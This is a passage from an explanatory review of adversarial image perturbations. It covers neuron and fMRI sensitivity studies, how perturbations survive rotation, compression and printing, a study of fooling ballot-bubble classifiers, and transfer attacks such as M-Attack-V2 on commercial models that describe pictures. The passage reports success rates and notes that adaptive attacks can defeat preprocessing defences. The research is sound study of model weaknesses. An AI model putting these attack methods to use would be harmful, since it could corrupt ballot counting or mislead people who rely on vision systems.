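Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the changes. Fifty people saw pairs of pictures, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether the two were identical. With the smallest changes, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changes that people almost never noticed in a brief glimpse could alter the responses of a monkey's neurons, though people might have noticed more with longer to look.

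Slightly larger changes overrode the sites' apparent category preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of size 2.5, or about 1.6 grey levels per value, made it respond to a dog as strongly as to its preferred category. Across 17 sites, the average size needed to do this was 4.0, or about 2.6 grey levels per value.

Guo and colleagues call it an "apparent paradox" that vision seems so stable when its neurons are this sensitive. Either people's recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the error by combining many neurons or at a later stage. The second possibility needs no special mechanism, because the team designed each perturbation for one site, and a judgement that draws on thousands of sites may hardly change when one responds wrongly.

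### Predictions from models of the brain

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) examined three regions of the human brain that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. They used existing fMRI recordings of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 unaltered photographs three times.

The researchers built models of these regions from 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. Each model passed a photograph through a network and used a weighted sum of one layer's activity to predict the response of each voxel. They fitted the weights on 485 photographs and tested them on the other 515. The standard models predicted the responses about equally well.

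Then they attacked the models, mostly with perturbations of *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> size 5, or about 3.3 grey levels per value. Using pilot data from a simple experiment in telling images apart, they judged this to be below the threshold at which people detect noise, but give no detection rates. The threshold probably depends on the viewing conditions, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants often noticed changes of about this size.

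The standard models predicted that these perturbations would greatly change the brain's response. In one example, they predicted that a perturbed face, which should have strongly activated the face region, would produce a response at the opposite extreme. Shuffling the noise removed almost all the effect. The adversarially trained models predicted much smaller changes.

The standard models also disagreed about which perturbations would matter. A perturbation that greatly changed one model's prediction usually had little effect on the others' predictions, even though all had predicted responses to ordinary photographs well. They cannot all be right about the same altered picture, so a model's success with ordinary photographs does not show that it can predict the brain's response to a perturbation.

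In a further test, McNeal and Ratan Murty let each perturbation grow until it changed the model's prediction by a fixed amount. The adversarially trained models needed larger changes, which people could see and make sense of. Perturbations for the face region made pictures look more or less like faces, and those for the scene region turned people into parts of the background. These perturbations also affected other models more often.

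Only the predictions for unaltered photographs have been checked against measured responses in these four people. The results for perturbed pictures, including the stability of the adversarially trained models, come only from the models, and McNeal and Ratan Murty say that new experiments must test them. Their argument that the adversarially trained models are more like the brain assumes that the brain responds little to changes people cannot see. Guo and colleagues' measurements only partly support this assumption, because IT neurons were far less sensitive than an ordinary network but still responded to very small changes.

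The conference abstract *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* reports that pictures designed with an adversarially trained network controlled the measured responses of IT neurons much better than pictures designed with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's pictures strengthened outlines, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary network's pictures mostly changed textures. But another conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, reports that adversarial training made models worse at predicting brain data, so models that resist perturbations are not always more accurate on ordinary pictures.

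### A response is not a percept

The table converts the changes to grey levels where the papers allow it.

| Study | Subjects | Pictures shown during recording | Change per pixel value (grey levels) | Visibly altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 14 people | Faces and objects, clean or altered | At most 48 for the attacks | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 people | Photographs, perturbed copies and fooling images | No total given | Slightly, apart from the fooling images |
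| Yuan and colleagues | 2 macaques | Faces and noise patterns, clean or altered | Typically 14 to 28 | Barely to plainly |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 macaque | Photographs, clean or altered | Typically 0.7 to 6.6 | Hardly at all at the smallest size |
| McNeal and Ratan Murty | 4 people | Unaltered photographs only | Typically 3.3, in models only | Judged undetectable, but never shown in the scanner |

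A change in the brain's response does not mean that anyone sees something different. With Guo and colleagues' largest perturbations, IT sites fired more strongly than they did for the categories that normally drive them most, yet the pictures usually did not look like those categories. The panda's speckle could likewise affect a neuron that normally responds to gibbons without making anyone see a gibbon, or even guess "gibbon" more often. To find a gibbon signal in the brain, an experiment would have to show that the speckle shifts the response towards the one real gibbons produce, and does so more than matched noise does, but even that result would not show that the viewer could use the signal.

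None of these five studies presented the altered panda during a recording, so it remains unknown whether its tiny changes affect activity in the visual cortex. Han and colleagues print the panda as an illustration, and their pictures with "gibbon" as the target label come closest in subject, but the limit on their changes was nearly fifty times the panda's. Guo and colleagues' smallest changes come closest in size, but they were designed to alter the responses of a monkey's neurons, not a network's label.

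## Tests under rotation, compression, printing and change of model

Zhou and Firestone left the panda out of their experiments partly because attacks like it are easy to undo. They write that even a small rotation or rescaling of the altered picture usually restores the original label, and that most attacks on flat images fail when the image is rotated, resized or blurred. They did not test these claims. If they are right, the "gibbon" label probably does not depend on anything shaped like an animal, since a photograph of a gibbon still shows a gibbon when it is slightly tilted.

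### What a small rotation does to the speckle

FGSM's small pushes to the pixel values add up only because they all agree with the network's gradient. Suppose that some disturbance leaves a share *p* of them in agreement and makes the rest push the wrong way. If all pushes count equally, the wrong ones cancel an equal number of right ones:

remaining effect = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The table shows the formula's results for the simple linear classifier used earlier, in which the full perturbation raised the gibbon score from −5.25 to +5.25.

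| Pushes that agree with the gradient | Effect that remains | Gibbon score | Probability of "gibbon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +5.25 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 80% | +3.15 | 96% |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 10% | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0% | −5.25 | 0.5% |

The original label returns as soon as agreement drops below 75%, when most of the pushes are still correct.

Elsayed and colleagues showed this on real networks with a control in which they turned the perturbations upside down. The perturbations fooled two networks on most pictures when upright but almost never when flipped, because they no longer lined up with the gradient.

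That control moved the speckle but not the photograph. Rotating the finished picture moves both together, so the comparison is not exact. If a network treated a tilted panda exactly like an upright one, its gradient would tilt with the picture, and each pixel change would still match it. How much a rotation weakens the attack therefore depends on the network as well as the speckle. A convolutional network handles sideways shifts fairly well because it applies the same filters everywhere, but rotating the picture does not rotate the filters. A vision transformer, the usual kind of self-attention network for pictures, divides the picture into a fixed grid of patches, so even a small shift changes what each patch contains.

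To measure the effect of moving the view, Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients in the area shared by two overlapping crops of the same picture, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For vision transformers, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered. Moving a square crop sideways by a ninth of its width reduces the shared area to 80%. A similarity of 0.1 leaves about a tenth of the effect, as 55% agreement does. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gradient pattern stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily. GoogLeNet is also convolutional, so the panda's speckle may survive a sideways shift better than the transformer figures suggest.

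Rotation and rescaling also blur the speckle. The pixels of a rotated picture don't line up with the original grid, so software usually calculates each new value as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. Averaging changes the panda little, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but it weakens the speckle. If the signs of the speckle are independent from pixel to pixel, averaging a block of 3 by 3 pixels reduces its typical size from ε to about a third of ε.

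In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a study of classifiers that read ballots, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) shrank altered images from 224 by 224 pixels to 40 by 50 and enlarged them again. This removed most of the adversarial signal. Each pixel of the small image covers about 25 original pixels, so averaging would shrink independent changes to about a fifth of their size.

Coarser patterns survive small shifts better. Suppose the perturbation moves sideways by one pixel while the gradient stays in place. If the signs of neighbouring pixels are independent, the perturbation's signs now match the gradient's at only 50% of pixels, and no effect remains. If the signs come in clumps four pixels wide, they still match at 87.5% of pixels, which leaves 75% of the effect. Even a two-degree rotation of a 224-pixel picture moves the middle of each edge by about four pixels.

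### Broad directions and small rotations

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works as long as it points in roughly the right direction and is strong enough. That seems hard to reconcile with the wrong label disappearing after a slight rotation of the picture.

The two findings are compatible because rotating a picture slightly can greatly change the perturbation's direction in the space of pixel values. For two patterns that raise or lower every pixel by the same amount, the cosine of the angle between them is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pixels that both patterns change in the same direction. If tilting the panda by two degrees reduces this share to 55%, the perturbation ends up 84 degrees from the direction that worked, almost at a right angle to it.

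Goodfellow and colleagues' condition still holds at 84 degrees, since any angle below 90 gives a push in the right direction, but the push is a tenth as strong. An attacker would need about ten times the ε for the same effect, which for the panda means about 10 grey levels instead of one. A perturbation's chance of surviving therefore depends on how much stronger it is than it needs to be. That margin is small at one grey level and was far larger in the attacks on handwritten digits, which used about 64.

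Moving the attack to another network raises the same problem, because the gradient changes even though the picture doesn't move. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. At ε = .25, perturbations aimed at all twelve networks caused the group to misread 91.1% of digits. Perturbations aimed at only one member still caused the group to misread 87.9%, so the twelve gradients must have had a lot in common.

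Adversarial training changes the gradient much more. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network made an adversarially trained one misclassify only 19.6% of digits. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network made the ordinary one misclassify 40.9%.

### Compression, printouts and road signs

JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink photograph files, deliberately removes fine detail. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every wave. The rounding is coarsest for the finest waves, which people see least well. At a common quality setting of 75, JPEG rounds the strength of each brightness wave to the nearest multiple of a step between roughly 5 and 60. In a random speckle with changes of one grey level, each wave has a typical strength of about 1, so most of the speckle rounds to zero.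 With changes of 16 grey levels, the typical strength is about 16, and much of the coarser part of the speckle remains.

Early results fit this calculation. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy reported in 2016 that JPEG compression often, but not always, undid small FGSM perturbations and was not enough to undo larger ones.

In the same year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed clean and altered photographs, photographed the printouts with a phone, and gave the results to a network. They had made the alterations with a version of FGSM at several strengths, and many of the altered pictures still fooled the network. A phone photograph changes the lighting, sharpness and angle together, so this result is evidence against the idea that any disturbance restores the correct label. But the photographer held the phone in front of a flat sheet of paper, and the viewing angle changed little.

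A road sign is harder to attack when it is seen from a moving car, because it grows from a few pixels to hundreds as the car approaches and the viewing angle keeps changing. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network would correctly classify most pictures of a perturbed sign taken from different distances and angles. Zhou and Firestone cite this work for their view that images with faint perturbations would almost certainly fail to fool a self-driving car. The clearly visible stickers on a stop sign described earlier, however, did fool a classifier from a moving vehicle.

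### Attacks that plan for the change

The perturbations that Lu and colleagues studied had not been designed to work across different views, and they failed to do so. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and colleagues (2017) looked for perturbations that would work on average over many views of an object, instead of on one fixed image. A change that helps in one view but hurts as much in another does not raise that average, so the search favours changes that help in most views.

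The results included the rendered objects that Zhou and Firestone later showed to people, such as the orange that a network labelled "power drill". Zhou and Firestone report that objects like these fooled the Inception V3 network from several angles and distances, and that some also worked when 3D-printed. For each object in their experiment, the network had given the wrong label with more than 95% confidence from at least three views. These objects show that not all adversarial examples are fragile under rotation, but their texture is plainly visible, so they do not show that a change of one grey level could also survive it.

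If rotation, blurring or compression removes a perturbation, a designer might use that step as a defence, applying it to images before the network receives them. This works against an attacker who does not know about the step, but an attacker who does can account for it when calculating the perturbation, and many such defences have failed for that reason. Mahmood and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which researchers propose a defence and test it with standard attacks, and others then break it with attacks adapted to it.

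They also found that a standard attack can fail even when a network isn't robust. Their ballot classifiers often produced probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. The error was then exactly zero, and so was its gradient, which gave the attack no direction to follow. With the standard measure of error, a ResNet-20 network still classified 64.4% of images correctly when the attack could set every pixel to any value. That can't be robustness, because such an attacker could replace an empty bubble with a filled one. With a different measure of error, the same attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, even when it could change each pixel by no more than 4 grey levels.

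Zhao and colleagues tested two defences against M-Attack-V2, their attack on commercial models that describe pictures. The attack searches for changes that work across many partial views of the picture, and in these tests it could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. The defences were JPEG compression at quality 75 and diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. The table shows how often the models gave a description close enough to the attacker's target picture.

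| Model | No defence | JPEG | Light purification | Heavy purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |

Compression made almost no difference for two of the three models. Heavy purification stopped nearly all the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues say that this comes close to regenerating the image, so it might also change details that a user needs. They did not report testing an attack that took the purification step into account, which would probably be more informative, given the history of such defences.

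### Printed and scanned ballots

The ballot study measured in detail how well such changes survive printing. In most of the United States, voters fill in small ovals called bubbles, and a scanner decides whether each is filled. Mahmood and colleagues asked whether a dishonest or hacked printing company could print bubbles that look empty to voters but that a classifier reads as filled. They did not know how voting machines classify bubbles, so they trained six classifiers of their own as stand-ins.

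Printing is a severe test for a faint pattern because an office laser printer cannot print grey. It uses dithering, which varies the density of black dots so that the eye blends them into a shade. The team printed at 1200 dots per inch and scanned at 200, so each scanned pixel covers a square of 36 dots. Adding or removing one dot changes the average shade of that square by about 7 grey levels. A perturbation of 4 grey levels is equivalent to about half a dot per scanned pixel, and one of 16 to a little over two dots.

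Printing lowered the classifiers' accuracy even on unaltered bubbles, from over 99% to under 90%, so the team trained another network to clean up the scans before classification. They then perturbed 500 empty bubbles for each classifier and counted how many it classified as filled before and after printing.

| Classifier | Unaltered, printed | 8 levels, on the computer | 8 levels, printed | 16 levels, on the computer | 16 levels, printed | 64 levels, printed |
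|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 15.2% | 100% | 77.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | 0% | 55% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 100% | 15.8% | 100% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 100% | 86.4% | 100% |

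At 16 grey levels, every attack succeeded on every bubble on the computer. After printing and scanning, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the classifier. How easily a classifier was fooled on the computer did not predict how well the attack would work after printing and scanning. At 8 levels on the computer, the attack on ResNet-20 always worked and the attack on CaiT never did, yet at 16 levels on paper, the CaiT attack did far better than the ResNet-20 attack.

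The linear classifier may be the most vulnerable because its gradient is the same for every image. Printer noise can weaken the perturbation but can't change that gradient. In a deep network, the same noise also changes the gradient, so fewer of the pixel changes align with it. The team did not test this explanation, and the linear classifier was also the least accurate on unaltered bubbles.

The attack on Twins succeeded about 16% of the time at every strength from 4 to 64 grey levels, although a stronger perturbation should survive printing better. The linear classifier misread 15.2% of the unaltered printed bubbles but only 1.6% of those altered by 4 levels. Mahmood and colleagues say they had not expected the irregular results for Twins and ResNet-20, and point out that the attack took no account of the printing. Success rates of a few per cent may therefore reflect chance differences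 in printing, scanning or cleaning as much as the perturbation.

Even low rates could change the result of a close election. In the team's example, a candidate is 2 percentage points behind in a race that 12% of voters leave blank. If a classifier read one in ten of the altered bubbles as filled, that candidate could win by half a point. An attacker who planned for the printer and the clean-up step, as Athalye and colleagues planned for changes of view, might also achieve higher rates.

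Mahmood and colleagues judged changes of up to 16 grey levels unnoticeable on printed ballots, but did not ask voters. White paper lacks the texture of fur or leaves, which can hide a pattern, although the printer's dots may hide it instead.

### Commercial models that describe pictures

Attacks on the leading commercial models have to rely on transfer, because outsiders cannot inspect those models' gradients. Unlike GoogLeNet, which chooses among 1000 labels, these models write free-form descriptions.

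Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful when another AI model scored the descriptions of the altered and target pictures as similar enough. The table gives the results for M-Attack-V2 at each limit on how much a pixel value could change. The first three columns of results come from 100 pairs of pictures, and the last from 1,000.

| Model | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels | 16 grey levels, 1,000 pairs |
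|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Not reported | Not reported | 97% | Not reported |

Results from 100 pairs are not very precise. In another run with the same limit of 16 grey levels, the attack succeeded against GPT-6 Luna 76% of the time instead of 58%. The larger sample is more reliable, and it shows that perturbations of this strength can transfer to current models.

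The measure of success is also lenient. The team had a short list of keywords for each target picture. In the run at 16 grey levels, 60% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions and 97% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's counted as successes, but only 20% and 48% contained all the keywords. In many of the successes, the model evidently recognised only part of the target picture.

OpenAI's newer models seem harder to fool than its older ones. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 between 96% and 100% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the model did before answering. But a different AI model judged those earlier tests, so the change of judge may explain part of the difference.

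Perturbations of similar size can differ greatly in how much they affect models other than the ones used to make them. With the same limit of 16 grey levels, an older method called AttackVLM changed pixel values by about 8.7 grey levels on average when it used a single stand-in model. It succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 3% of the time. M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, made slightly smaller changes and succeeded 40%, 40% and 85% of the time, respectively. It used several stand-ins and matched parts of pictures instead of whole ones. Using more stand-ins is not enough by itself, because another method, SGHA-Attack, used three and also succeeded at most 3% of the time.

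### Does noise that survives look like its target?

If a perturbation has to work on many networks and from many views, it cannot depend on the exact position of single pixels. It needs coarser patterns, which people see more easily. In the conjecture mentioned earlier, which they call "knowable noise", Zhou and Firestone also expect people to see a resemblance to the target if the noise is visible, survives transformations and transfers to other systems, and if the system under attack recognises images as accurately as people do.

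The conjecture does not apply to the panda's speckle, because the speckle is not visible and, by their account, does not survive transformations. It suggests, though, that a version of the attack better able to survive them might start to look a little like a gibbon.

Several informal observations support this. Zhou and Firestone remark that the sticker that makes a network call a banana a toaster looks quite like a toaster. They also report that the inventors of the patches in the corner of a photograph noticed that some of them looked like tiny versions of the target. Elsayed and colleagues thought that their cat looked more like a dog when they used more networks to perturb it. Zhao and colleagues write that when their attack succeeded, the perturbation showed clearer shapes related to the target, and that the target pictures tended to be neat, with the object in the middle. In each case,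 the observers already knew the target, which makes a resemblance much easier to find.

The experiment with rendered objects is a fairer test, because the participants did not know the answers. Those objects had to fool a network from several angles, and Zhou and Firestone used only the ones that did so with high confidence. If surviving a change of view made a perturbation easier to read, people should have done especially well on them. Yet they agreed with the network more often than chance on only 78% of the objects, while other participants did so on 94% of the patterned fooling images and all 22 photographs with a noisy patch. The sets differ in too many other ways for this result to refute the conjecture, but it does not support it.

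The images on which nearly all of Dujmović and colleagues' ten networks agreed are harder to reconcile with this view. Their patterns were visible and they transferred well between networks, yet people chose the networks' label no more often than chance when the other labels also looked plausible. Zhou and Firestone could reply that people did better than chance when the other labels were random, and that an image can resemble its target while resembling similar things at least as much.

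The pattern that separates handwritten 3s from 7s is a weaker counterexample. Tanay and Griffin disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about whether people can read it, and a classifier that only distinguishes two digits does far less than people, who recognise a wide range of images.

Current commercial models come closer to that than the networks of 2018 did, and M-Attack-V2 transfers to several of them. Participants could often see its changes at 16 grey levels, but Zhao and colleagues asked them only whether a picture had been altered. A new study could test the conjecture by showing new participants the same pictures, each with two possible targets, and asking which target the picture resembled more. The unaltered photographs would serve as controls.
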